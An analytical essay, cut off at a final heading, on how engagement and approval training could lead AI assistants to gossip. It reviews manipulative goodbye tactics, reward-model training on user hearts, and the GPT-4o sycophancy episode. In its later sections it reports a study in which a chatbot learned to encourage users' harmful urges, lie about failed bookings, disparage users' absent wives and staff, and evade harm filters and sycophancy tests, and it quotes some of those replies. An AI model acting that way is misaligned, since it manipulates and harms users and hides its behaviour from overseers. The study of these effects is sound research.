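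A more recent trial suggests that what a chatbot discloses has to fit the user's situation. In *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport*, Oh, Jung and colleagues (2026) had people discuss career worries with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and analysed 170 of the conversations. One version of the chatbot made no disclosures. Another added generic remarks like "I've felt that too". The third took on an invented persona who had faced a similar problem. For a user worried about getting into AI research, for example, it might become a 26-year-old computer science graduate who had struggled to find a research post.

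The generic remarks improved rapport only a little. The persona improved it more, especially how relevant users found the chatbot and how much of a bond they felt with it. After the persona revealed something intimate, users did the same in their next message 62% of the time, compared with 25% after its other messages. For the generic version, the figures were 43% and 45%, so its disclosures made no difference. However, users had picked their persona from a list of five, and Oh and colleagues acknowledge that having a choice may have raised the ratings.

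This gives some support to Krueger and Osler's idea that gossip appeals to people because it seems tailored to them. A remark about the colleague Maya just mentioned is closely tailored to her. But the persona talked about its own invented past, so nobody else's reputation was at stake.

An assistant may become likeable without disclosing anything. According to *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026), users felt 0.76 points closer to a model at its warmest than at its least warm. The equivalent gain in closeness from competence was 0.41 points. If a gossiping assistant is also friendlier than the one it is compared with, the friendliness alone could explain a better rating.

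Too much familiarity can also put people off. For *CompanionSim*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) generated 2,240 conversations between simulated users and chatbots, most of which showed some companion-like behaviour, such as validating the user or claiming to have feelings. They asked 628 Americans and, in a second study, 3,646 people in four countries to rate the chatbots. On average, companion-like behaviour made the chatbots slightly less likeable and less trusted, by roughly a tenth of a point or less on the overall comparisons. Raters reacted particularly badly to chatbots calling the user "my darling". They were reading conversations they weren't part of, and endearments may feel different to the person receiving them. Still, the result suggests that behaviour that builds intimacy between people may not do so when it comes from a chatbot.

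### The hint of something untold

A machine can also hold users' attention by withholding a disclosure. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps, each after a short conversation. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used emotional pressure, with rates from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Most of the pressure took the form of guilt or neediness. Hints that the user would miss something, such as an offer to show a selfie, appeared in about 58 of the five apps' 1,000 replies.

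The researchers then tested these tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4 and were told to say goodbye. In the control group, the chatbot wished them a calm and peaceful day. In another group, it replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent |
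|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| "One more thing" | 3.60 | 98 |
| Refusal to let the user leave | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 1.46 | 55 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 |

The hint of something untold did better than every other tactic, and it worked through curiosity. The researchers read 50 of the conversations that continued after the hint and found signs of curiosity in all of them, typically a reply like "Sure what is it?" A follow-up experiment with 1,160 people confirmed this. After a 15-minute chat, those who got the hint scored 68 out of 100 for curiosity, compared with 52 for those who got a plain farewell. Both groups expected to enjoy more conversation about equally, with scores of 57 and 58.

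The hint also seems to do the company little harm. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange and imagined using the app. They saw the hint as more manipulative than a plain farewell, but they were no more inclined to give up the app or warn others about it. A reply in which the chatbot grabbed the user by the arm made them much more inclined to leave.

De Freitas and colleagues didn't use hints about third parties, but such hints could keep a user talking. If Maya is logging off and the assistant adds "there's something about Daniel you may want to know", she has a practical reason to ask as well as idle curiosity. She could ask without liking the assistant any better, so gossip could raise engagement even if the evidence that it makes listeners like the speaker turned out to be worthless. A developer who counts messages would then see a benefit that one who counts thumbs-up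 ratings might not.

The effect may well be smaller outside the laboratory. Participants said goodbye because the instructions told them to, so most had no pressing reason to leave. The experiments also ended after one conversation, so they can't show whether people come back more often or learn to ignore "one more thing" after a few disappointments.

### Shared acquaintances, risk and novelty

These findings may not carry over to gossip about Daniel, since users and assistants have few acquaintances in common. The Yale robot could gossip about the experimenter because the participant had met her. A chatbot can't easily make up for this by inventing friends. When the chatbots studied by Anthis and colleagues claimed to have a sister or a friend, raters trusted them less in both studies and found them less likeable in the larger one.

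But users bring up their own acquaintances, and people are quite willing to discuss someone with a listener who has never met that person. On the Taiwanese forum that Hua and colleagues examined, 404 of 423 episodes of gossip about peers came from a single board about relationships, where people described partners, former partners and love interests to strangers. An assistant can take part in such talk as easily as a stranger can, but contributing anything new is harder. Krueger and Osler point out that wildly implausible gossip can make the hearer feel less close to the speaker and doubt everything else the speaker has said. Maya might well ask how an assistant got the information that Daniel is job-hunting, unless she knows that it can search the office mail. None of the robot or chatbot experiments used a target whom only the user knew, so they do little to answer this objection.

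The studies are more useful for answering the objection that a machine risks nothing by confiding. Visitors kept the sociable robot's secret, and users opened up to a persona they had chosen from a list themselves. So a machine doesn't have to be really vulnerable for people to respond to its confidences, at least when it talks about itself.

The absence of risk even attracts some users. In *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026), people with AI partners told interviewers that a human might gossip about them or share screenshots of their chats. One trusted their AI partner more than their best friend. This suggests that gossiping could damage trust in an assistant more than trust in a person. Maya expects some indiscretion from her colleagues. But if she confides in an assistant because she believes it never repeats anything, she has evidence that she was wrong when it tells her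 a secret about Daniel.

The hardest objection to answer is that people may be responding to the machine's novelty. The robot experiments lasted between 20 and 45 minutes, and probably few participants had much experience of a robot that gossips or confesses. Chatbots are more familiar, and 95.5% of the people in the King's College London trial had used ChatGPT. De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of chat, but that rules out only an effect that fades within minutes. Unfamiliarity may also make people less receptive. In the ratings collected by Anthis and colleagues, people who used AI less often tended to dislike companion-like behaviour more, so a more experienced public might be more receptive.

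No published study appears to have repeated the robot gossip experiments with a current language model, or to have followed the same listeners for several weeks. The interviews about AI partners do cover longer relationships, and some people shared more as they grew closer to the AI. But people who had tired of an AI partner and left were unlikely to take part.

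## How user engagement becomes a training signal

Maya may enjoy hearing about Daniel, but her enjoyment can change the assistant only if it leaves a trace, such as a heart on the reply or a visit the next day, and the company uses it. The company can use it during training, through a reward model, or afterwards, in an A/B test to pick a version for release. Meta has described the first method in detail, and OpenAI used both for a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

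### Why Meta chose hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* lists other signals that a company could train on, including thumbs, the tone of the user's next message, whether the user continues the conversation, and whether they return the next day. Meta's researchers wanted a signal that was common enough to collect in bulk, clearly positive or negative, and correlated with long-term satisfaction.

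Meta used retention to measure long-term satisfaction. It compared people's reactions on their first day with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, adjusting for factors such as the number of prompts each person had sent. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies a person hearted was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down ratings with 7% lower odds. Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted who would come back.

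The relationship between hearts and retention is modest. If 30% of people who heart no replies stayed, about 32% of people who heart one reply in ten, a rate 10 percentage points higher, would stay. It is also only a correlation. People who already like the assistant probably give more hearts and return more often, so getting them to give more hearts might not bring them back.

### Predicting hearts

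Only about 0.1% of replies receive a heart, which is too few to train an assistant on directly. The researchers collected a million replies from real conversations, each with up to ten earlier turns, and raised the share of hearted replies to 10%. They trained a reward model on this data to estimate how likely a reply was to get a heart. Given one reply with a heart and one without, the model scored the hearted reply higher 85% of the time.

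The reward model had two weaknesses that would matter if an assistant started to gossip. It distinguished poorly between factual and false replies, so it might score an invented story about Daniel as highly as a true one. It also sometimes gave justified refusals low scores, because users seldom give refusals a heart. If Maya asked whether Daniel was having an affair, a reply that declined to speculate could score lower than one that speculated. The researchers tried to filter such cases out of the training data, but this helped only slightly, so they relied on a separate safety reward to compensate.

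However, the replies that users hearted were mostly encouraging, and many included a goodbye. Meta's description doesn't suggest that users gave hearts for unflattering remarks about other people. Such remarks may have been too rare to notice, or Meta may not have looked for them.

### Training the assistant on the predictions

Meta trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each version used a reward model for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for safety, weighted 0.3, both trained on the judgments of paid annotators. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate version and 0.3 in the aggressive version, the same weight as safety. During training, the model wrote four replies to each prompt, and the update pushed it towards the reply with the highest score. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the original model.

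Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the three rewards did not all apply to the same replies. The safety prompts were deliberate attempts to get harmful answers, while the prompts for the heart reward came from ordinary users. As Meta describes the set-up, a gossipy reply to an everyday message like Maya's would have been scored for its appeal but not for its safety.

Meta then ran an A/B test in which each version answered at least a million prompts.

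| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The increases are small in absolute terms. The baseline version got about 1,000 hearts per million replies and the aggressive version about 1,280, a 28% rise that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 9.7% rise only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.034). The calculation also treated every prompt as independent, even though one person may have sent many of them, so the evidence for the 9.7% rise is weaker than it looks.

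The paper's results don't support its introduction's claim that the 28% increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to 12.7%, and the moderate version did no better.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. Users are most likely to complain about a partner or friend in relationship support conversations, so these also give an assistant the most opportunity to judge someone who is absent. The researchers counted hearts in these conversations but did not report what the model wrote about the people users discussed.

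### What the hearts taught the model

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. The model also began to say goodbye when the user wasn't ending the conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, because people often use a heart to close a conversation. In one of Meta's examples, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version answered each time with good wishes and a farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also ended replies with a question like "How can I help you further?" about half as often as the baseline.

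The training taught the model to produce whatever tended to come just before a heart, which was often a goodbye. Meta picked this signal for its link to retention, so we might have expected the model to learn to keep people talking, but the training never measured how long they talked. Meta didn't report whether people returned to the optimized versions more often, so we don't know whether the signal improved retention.

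Whether training encourages gossip should depend heavily on what the company records. Suppose the assistant ends a reply to Maya with "there's something else about Daniel, if you want to hear it". A reward model trained on hearts might score this reply poorly because it leaves the conversation open. A reward model that predicts whether Maya will send another message would probably score it highly, like the "one more thing" that De Freitas and colleagues tested. "You've been more than patient with Daniel, and I'm proud of you" is closer to what people heart. It flatters Maya and implicitly criticizes Daniel without revealing a secret.

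### Training on longer conversations

Chai Research, which runs a companion app, had already tried rewarding continued conversation. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) set out to make the company's chatbots more engaging without paying annotators. They used 50 million partial conversations. In the simplest version, they labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent another message after it, and trained a small reward model to predict this label. At each turn, the chatbot then generated four candidate replies, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted engagement.

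The researchers didn't update the chatbot itself, so the reward model could only pick among replies the chatbot already produced. Even so, the company reports that this approach made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%, though conversations grew by only 17% in the 30-day test that produced the retention figure.

That test compared three reward models, each with its own group of new users, against a chatbot with no reward model. One of the models predicted both whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would keep the reply instead of pressing a button to regenerate it.

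| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points either way. Avoiding replies that people wanted to replace barely lengthened conversations, but it seems to have improved retention about twice as much as rewarding replies that kept people talking. A company that cares about return visits therefore has no strong reason to reward the longest chats. A half-told secret that keeps Maya chatting for ten more messages may not bring her back next week.

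Explicit ratings were less useful. Users gave four stars, the maximum, to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four-star ratings had no detectable effect on conversation length. A model trained to predict ratings of three or more stars lengthened conversations by about 10%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies helped more than seeking excellent ones.

Irvine and colleagues also planned to train the chatbot with the reward model, in a repeating cycle with new user conversations. They didn't examine which kinds of replies the reward model scored highly, so nobody knows whether gossip was among them. When De Freitas and colleagues tested companion apps two years later, five put emotional pressure on departing users, and Chai did so least often. The app had probably changed by then, but this is some evidence that companies interested in engagement don't all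 use the same tactics.

### Selection by A/B test

A company can also favour retention without including it in a reward model. Suppose engineers train five candidate versions of an assistant on slightly different data, and one happens to gossip more than the others. If its users return most often and the company releases the version with the highest return rate, all users get the more gossipy assistant, even though no one rewarded a gossipy reply. Engineers then build the next update on that version, so the habit may persist.

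Each test influences the assistant less than reinforcement learning does, because a test selects one version out of a handful, while training scores a huge number of individual replies. But companies update their assistants often, and engineers learn from each test which changes are likely to win the next one.

Reward models make this kind of selection easier. Meta's researchers ran their heart predictor on replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts from each of ten earlier models, none of which Meta had directly optimized for hearts. The predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in heart reactions when the models went live. The researchers recommend using the score, alongside checks on safety and accuracy, to block releases that would reduce hearts. A company that does this can select versions for predicted hearts before any user tries them, even if the versions were trained without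 a heart reward.

An A/B test compares whole versions of an assistant, including features that have nothing to do with conversation. Irvine and colleagues found that delaying replies by one second shortened conversations by 3%. A version that tends to gossip could therefore win because it is faster or better at coding. A week-long test would also miss slow effects, such as a loss of trust in an assistant that gossips.

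### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, involved both routes. OpenAI said in its post-mortem that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test appeared to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the new version because of the favourable data, despite the testers' doubts.

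The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The post-mortem doesn't specify what the favourable data were. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives more detail. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful for A/B testing. According to four employees, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate users and keep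 them talking, but the company released it anyway.

If the employees' account is right, daily return visits helped select a sycophantic model. The employees were anonymous, but their account fits what OpenAI has published about its A/B tests. This case is the best public example of the selection process described above, though it concerns flattery rather than gossip.

The cause of the sycophancy is less certain. OpenAI's first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later post-mortem blamed a combination of changes, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts mentions retraining the model without the thumbs data, which would have shown how much that data contributed to the sycophancy.

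The rollback also didn't remove sycophancy from ChatGPT. The restored version dated from March and was one of "the last couple of" updates that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described as too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because it had improved at maths, science and coding. An unwanted habit can evidently remain in a product because it arrived with improvements the company wants to keep.

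GPT-4o had been learning from users' preferences before April. In *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report that training on one-click feedback produced a "'wow' bump" in ChatGPT's daily active users, according to a person who worked on the model. Much of this feedback came from pairs of replies that ChatGPT showed users millions of times a day, asking which they preferred. Schechner and colleagues also report that early versions trained heavily on user feedback showed little improvement in science or reasoning, and that engineers kept using the method despite warnings from some staff that overuse could make the model unsafe.

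This suggests that a company can increase engagement by training only on approval. If so, a habit that users like could help bring them back, even if nobody at the company rewarded return visits. However, the claim about daily users comes from one unnamed person and includes no figure.

### What companies say they optimize for

OpenAI made the most direct recent statement in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026): "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." The company was about to test ads on its free and cheapest paid plans, and more time in the app would mean more opportunities to show them. By May, it planned to extend the test to five more countries, including Britain and Japan, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*.

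The statement is only about time. Five months earlier, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI had also rejected time spent and clicks as measures of success. But it said it does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. The two statements are compatible, since an assistant could answer Maya in thirty seconds and still do better on return visits if she came back every morning for the latest on Daniel.

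Other evidence confirms that return visits matter to OpenAI. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the newer, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo shows that employees had a reason to favour versions that brought people back, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI trained its models on return visits, because a company can also reach such a target through new features or marketing.

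OpenAI also kept using signals from users after the April episode, although it said in August that it had changed how it used them. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a component that decides which model should answer each question and learns continuously from, among other things, which responses users prefer. This affects which model answers, but not necessarily what it writes. Altman's December 2025 memo was broader. In it, according to Schechner and colleagues, he told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals".

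Some of OpenAI's decisions suggest the opposite. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was cold. In February 2026 the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite protests from users attached to it. OpenAI probably lost little by this, since Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1% of users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the old model each day. The retirement is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than retiring a popular model would have been.

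Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reports that the default model OpenAI introduced in May 2026 is supposed to avoid unnecessary follow-up questions when users casually ask for advice. Such questions are an obvious way to prolong a chat, so avoiding them fits the claim that OpenAI doesn't optimize for time. It is little evidence of whether the company optimizes for approval, because Meta's model also asked fewer questions after training on heart reactions.

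Anthropic, which makes Claude, has taken a clearer position on the incentive. In February 2026, it announced in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would not carry advertisements, partly because they would give the company a reason to maximize how long people use Claude and how often they return. It pointed out that the most useful conversation might be a short one. But Anthropic also sells subscriptions, and people are more likely to keep paying for something they use often. Anthropic didn't say in the announcement whether ratings or return visits influence how it trains Claude or decides which version to release.

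Meta's researchers have been more open about wanting to go further, proposing in July 2025 to extend their method to "long-term satisfaction metrics like retention, engagement, and trust". They also warned that retention is much harder to predict from a single reply than a heart reaction is, because so much else happens before someone returns. They didn't report training a model on retention.

Outsiders can't verify most of these statements, because companies rarely publish their reward weights or the measures they use to decide A/B tests. Lawsuits may eventually reveal more. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and that many of their claims are similar to those that states had recently settled with Meta. These claims are allegations, but if the cases proceed, courts could order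 OpenAI to hand over internal documents about how it selects its models.

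## How training can spread a rare conversational habit

Suppose an assistant shares a confidence about someone's colleague in one reply out of a thousand, and users like those replies slightly more. Whether training makes this a common habit depends on how much extra reward the replies receive and how far the developer lets the model change. A formula gives the answer for an idealized form of training. Experimental results are less clear-cut, but in one experiment a chatbot trained on simulated approval started to disparage a user's wife and staff.

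### The formula for an idealized case

Developers usually penalize a model for drifting away from its original behaviour, as Meta did when it trained on hearts. The standard penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved. Take a single prompt, such as Maya's request for a message to Daniel. Let π₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives the reply y, π(y) the probability after training, r(y) the reply's reward, and β the strength of the penalty. Training tries to maximize the average reward minus the penalty:

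Σ π(y)·r(y) − β · Σ π(y)·log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Both sums run over all possible replies. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the solution step by step. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the derivation adds a term with a multiplier λ that enforces this. Setting the derivative for each reply to zero gives:

r(y) − β·(log[π(y) / π₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

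Solving for π(y), with C as a constant that is the same for every reply, gives:

π(y) = C · π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

Ideal training therefore multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

Now divide the replies into those that contain a particular move, such as a confidence about a colleague, and those that don't. Let p be the move's initial frequency, and suppose that every reply with the move earns the same reward and every reply without it earns the same lower reward. Let k be the difference between the two rewards divided by β. The move's new frequency is:

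p′ = p·e^k / (1 − p + p·e^k)

For example, a reward advantage of 0.3 with a penalty strength of 0.1 gives k = 3. A move that starts in 0.1% of replies would end up at these frequencies:

| k | Growth factor e^k | New frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 3 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 148 | 12.9% |
| 7 | 1,097 | 52% |

Results from Meta's chatbot provide a rough check on the formula. The share of replies containing "bye" was 0.72% with no weight on hearts and 2.8% in the aggressive version. The odds against a "bye" therefore fell by a factor of four, from about 138 to 1 to about 35 to 1, which implies a k of about 1.4. The moderate version's 2.0% implies a k of about 1.0. The aggressive version put three times as much weight on hearts as the moderate one, so if k had grown in proportion, about 14% of its replies would have contained "bye", rather than 2.8%. Training may have stopped short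 of the optimum, the other rewards may have discouraged the habit, and a farewell suits only some conversations. The formula is therefore more useful for understanding what drives the spread of a habit than for predicting how common it will become.

Replies that share a move don't all earn the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that a behaviour becomes more common on a given prompt exactly when the average of e^(r/β) is higher among replies that show it than among replies that don't. This average gives great weight to the highest rewards. Suppose that nine in ten gossipy replies score one β below a neutral reply and the tenth scores four β above it. Gossip scores worse on average, yet training makes it almost six times as common while it is still rare, and about 94% of gossipy replies are then the high-scoring kind. A developer who checked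 only the average rating of gossipy replies would expect gossip to decline.

Shapira and colleagues also tested whether reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions with a wrong belief attached, generated 64 replies to each that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average. As the researchers sampled more replies and kept the one with the highest score, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest.

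They conjecture that the bias would be worse if the person who wrote the prompt also rated the reply, because people favour answers that match their own beliefs. User feedback usually works this way, as when Maya rates a reply about Daniel.

### Picking the best of four replies

A developer can also train a model to imitate whichever of its replies a reward model scores highest. Suppose the model writes four replies to each prompt, and a reply that contains the move always outscores one that doesn't. The winner then contains the move unless all four replies lack it, so if p is the share of replies with the move, the share of winners with it is 1 − (1 − p)^4. If the model imitates the winners perfectly and the developer repeats the process, a move that starts in 0.2% of replies rises to 0.8%, 3.2%, 12%, 40% and 87% over five rounds.

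This is an upper bound on what selection and imitation can do, because no real habit wins every time. A reply that shares a confidence about Daniel might lose to one with a better draft of the message. If a reply with a confidence came top of its four only half the time, the share of such replies would roughly double each round instead of quadrupling, and would reach about 6% after five rounds. If it came top a quarter of the time, as it would by chance, the share wouldn't grow.

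Repetition matters under a KL penalty too. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which is about diffusion models (often used to generate images), notes that the effect of the reward can accumulate if the developer keeps replacing the reference model with the latest one. In the formula, the values of k add up, so five updates with k = 1 would take a habit from 0.1% to 12.9%, just as one update with k = 5 would. A company that builds each release on the previous one could reach that rate without any single update looking drastic.

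### What keeps a habit rare

Reward can strengthen only what the model already produces. If p is zero, p′ is zero too, however large k is. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) makes the same point about training with no effective penalty, where the optimum is the highest-scoring reply the original model could have given. A language model gives almost any sentence some probability in theory, so the practical limit is whether the sentence turns up during training. A reply with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 samples.

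This probably offers little protection against gossip, because gossip is common in the text that models learn from. A model may also reach an extreme reply in small steps. It might begin by sympathizing with Maya, then blame Daniel a little, then say something damning about him. Rewarding each step would make the next more likely.

The advantage may also be too small to matter. With k = 0.1, a habit grows only from 0.1% to 0.11%. A reward model may also fail to detect a real advantage if the habit is rare. Meta's users gave a heart to about one reply in a thousand. Suppose that one reply in a thousand contained gossip and that gossip doubled the chance of a heart. A million replies would then include about 1,000 gossipy ones, which would receive about two hearts in total instead of one. A reward model couldn't learn much from one extra heart, so it would have to score gossip by its resemblance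 to other replies. That score might well be high, because gossip often sounds warm and takes the user's side.

A competing reward can cancel or reverse the advantage. If approval contributes +3 to k and a safety reward contributes −4, the net k is −1, and the habit shrinks from 0.1% to about 0.04%. This works only if the safety reward applies to the same replies, which it didn't in Meta's training.

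### A chatbot trained on simulated approval

The most detailed experiment on training for user approval comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and repeated the following loop:

1. The chatbot answered users whose feedback came from another language model.
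2. That model rated the replies from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.
3. The researchers took the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as the equivalent of a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down.
4. They trained the chatbot on both sets with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that needs only replies labelled good or bad, not pairs to compare.

The conversations began from about 128,000 opening messages, most written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and covered four settings. In the main runs, every user was "gameable", the researchers' term for a user who could give a harmful reply a good rating.

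| Setting | What the chatbot learned to do | Average rating before | Average rating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk: the user feels a harmful urge, such as to drink or steal | Encourage the urge | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking help: the booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or steer the user away from booking | 2.9 | 8.3 |
| Advice on a risky action the user is unsure about | Leave out the dangers | 8.4 | 9.5 |
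| Political questions | Agree with the user, however extreme the view | 6.8 | 9.6 |

The original model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on risky actions. KTO had no special mechanism for finding new tactics and relied on random variation between replies, yet the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This is evidence against assuming that a habit will stay rare because safety training made it rare at first.

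Some of what the chatbot learned carried over to settings it hadn't trained on. The version trained on risky actions also lied about bookings, where it averaged a rating of 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the original model. The version trained on therapy talk scored 9.6 on political questions. But the version trained on bookings did no better than the original at pleasing therapy users.

### When only 2% of users reward the habit

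Not everyone who confides in a chatbot wants encouragement to steal, so in a second version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users were gameable. The rest gave good ratings for good advice. The chatbot received notes on each user, as an assistant with memory might. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in gameable users and gave almost everyone else appropriate advice. The ratings show how hard this would be to notice:

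| Chatbot | Average rating from gameable users | Average rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 |
| Trained with all users gameable | 8.6 | 1.4 |
| Trained with 2% gameable | 6.5 | 7.1 |

When all the users in training were gameable, users who weren't gameable found the chatbot intolerable, so a company would soon notice the problem. When only 2% were gameable, both groups liked the chatbot more than the original, so an A/B test would show only an improvement.

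One pair of replies from the 2% version is especially relevant to gossip. A restaurant owner named Mateo writes that he yelled at his sous-chef over a minor mistake and snapped at his wife. He blames himself and wants to manage his anger. When the notes describe him as independent, the chatbot praises his courage in admitting the harm and asks what causes his anger. When the notes describe him as easily influenced, it tells him "your staff and family are weak and incompetent", says his wife should be "more submissive", and advises him to yell more often.

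This is the closest published example of approval training leading a chatbot to disparage absent people. Mateo hadn't asked for an opinion of his wife or his staff. The chatbot's only information about them was what he had written, and none of it reflected badly on them. But the reply contains no secret and no request for confidentiality, and it is far cruder than anything a company would likely release. The simulated users rewarded the chatbot for endorsing their bad behaviour, and blaming other people was one way to do that. Williams and colleagues wrote the near-identical pair to illustrate the contrast, and they didn't count how often the chatbot disparaged third parties.

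The notes don't have to mention gullibility. In follow-up experiments with half the users gameable, the researchers replaced the character traits with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour even faster. When there were no notes and the opening messages were identical, it used the conversation to tell the two groups apart, though it made many mistakes. About 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

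In another variant, the chatbot wrote out its reasoning before replying to a user tempted to go back to methamphetamine. One aim it wrote down was to "validate his beliefs to keep him coming back to therapy". The training had never measured whether users came back. Williams and colleagues caution that such text may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so this is weak evidence that the chatbot was pursuing retention. In a further example, a married user asked whether he should take the drug. The chatbot recommended it and added that his marriage was probably holding him back, though he had said nothing against his wife.

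### Remedies that failed

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler was to mix ordinary safety training data into every round. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up 75% of the mix.

The other remedy was to have a second model, GPT-4o-mini, filter out harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that kept the harmful conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and the chatbot sometimes learned a subtler way to please users. In the booking setting, it stopped claiming false success and instead cast doubt on whether the user would enjoy the event. The filtering model missed this, even though it could see that the booking tool had failed and had instructions to look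 for deception.

In the therapy setting, the judge removed most of the harmful examples. The chatbot learned to encourage users anyway, apparently from borderline conversations that had passed the filter. In one published reply, it tells a truck driver whose doctor wants him to stop smoking, "Your doctor might not get it, but I do." The driver had already complained that the doctor didn't understand his job, so the chatbot was echoing him. This reply is much more plausible for an assistant than the one to Mateo. It builds rapport with the user by criticizing an absent person, and a judge looking for harm could easily let it through. If a filter removes open attacks on Daniel, we should expect milder remarks like this to remain.

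Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. On two sycophancy tests, the original model scored 0.14 and 0.31, and the version trained with 2% gameable users scored 0.13 and 0.30. Some other versions scored worse. When all the therapy users were gameable, for instance, the first score rose to 0.21. Adding safety data brought the scores down to 0.06 and 0.24, below those of the original model, so a developer who relied on these tests would have concluded that the remedy had worked, even though the chatbot still encouraged harmful behaviour in therapy conversations.

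### How far the experiment applies

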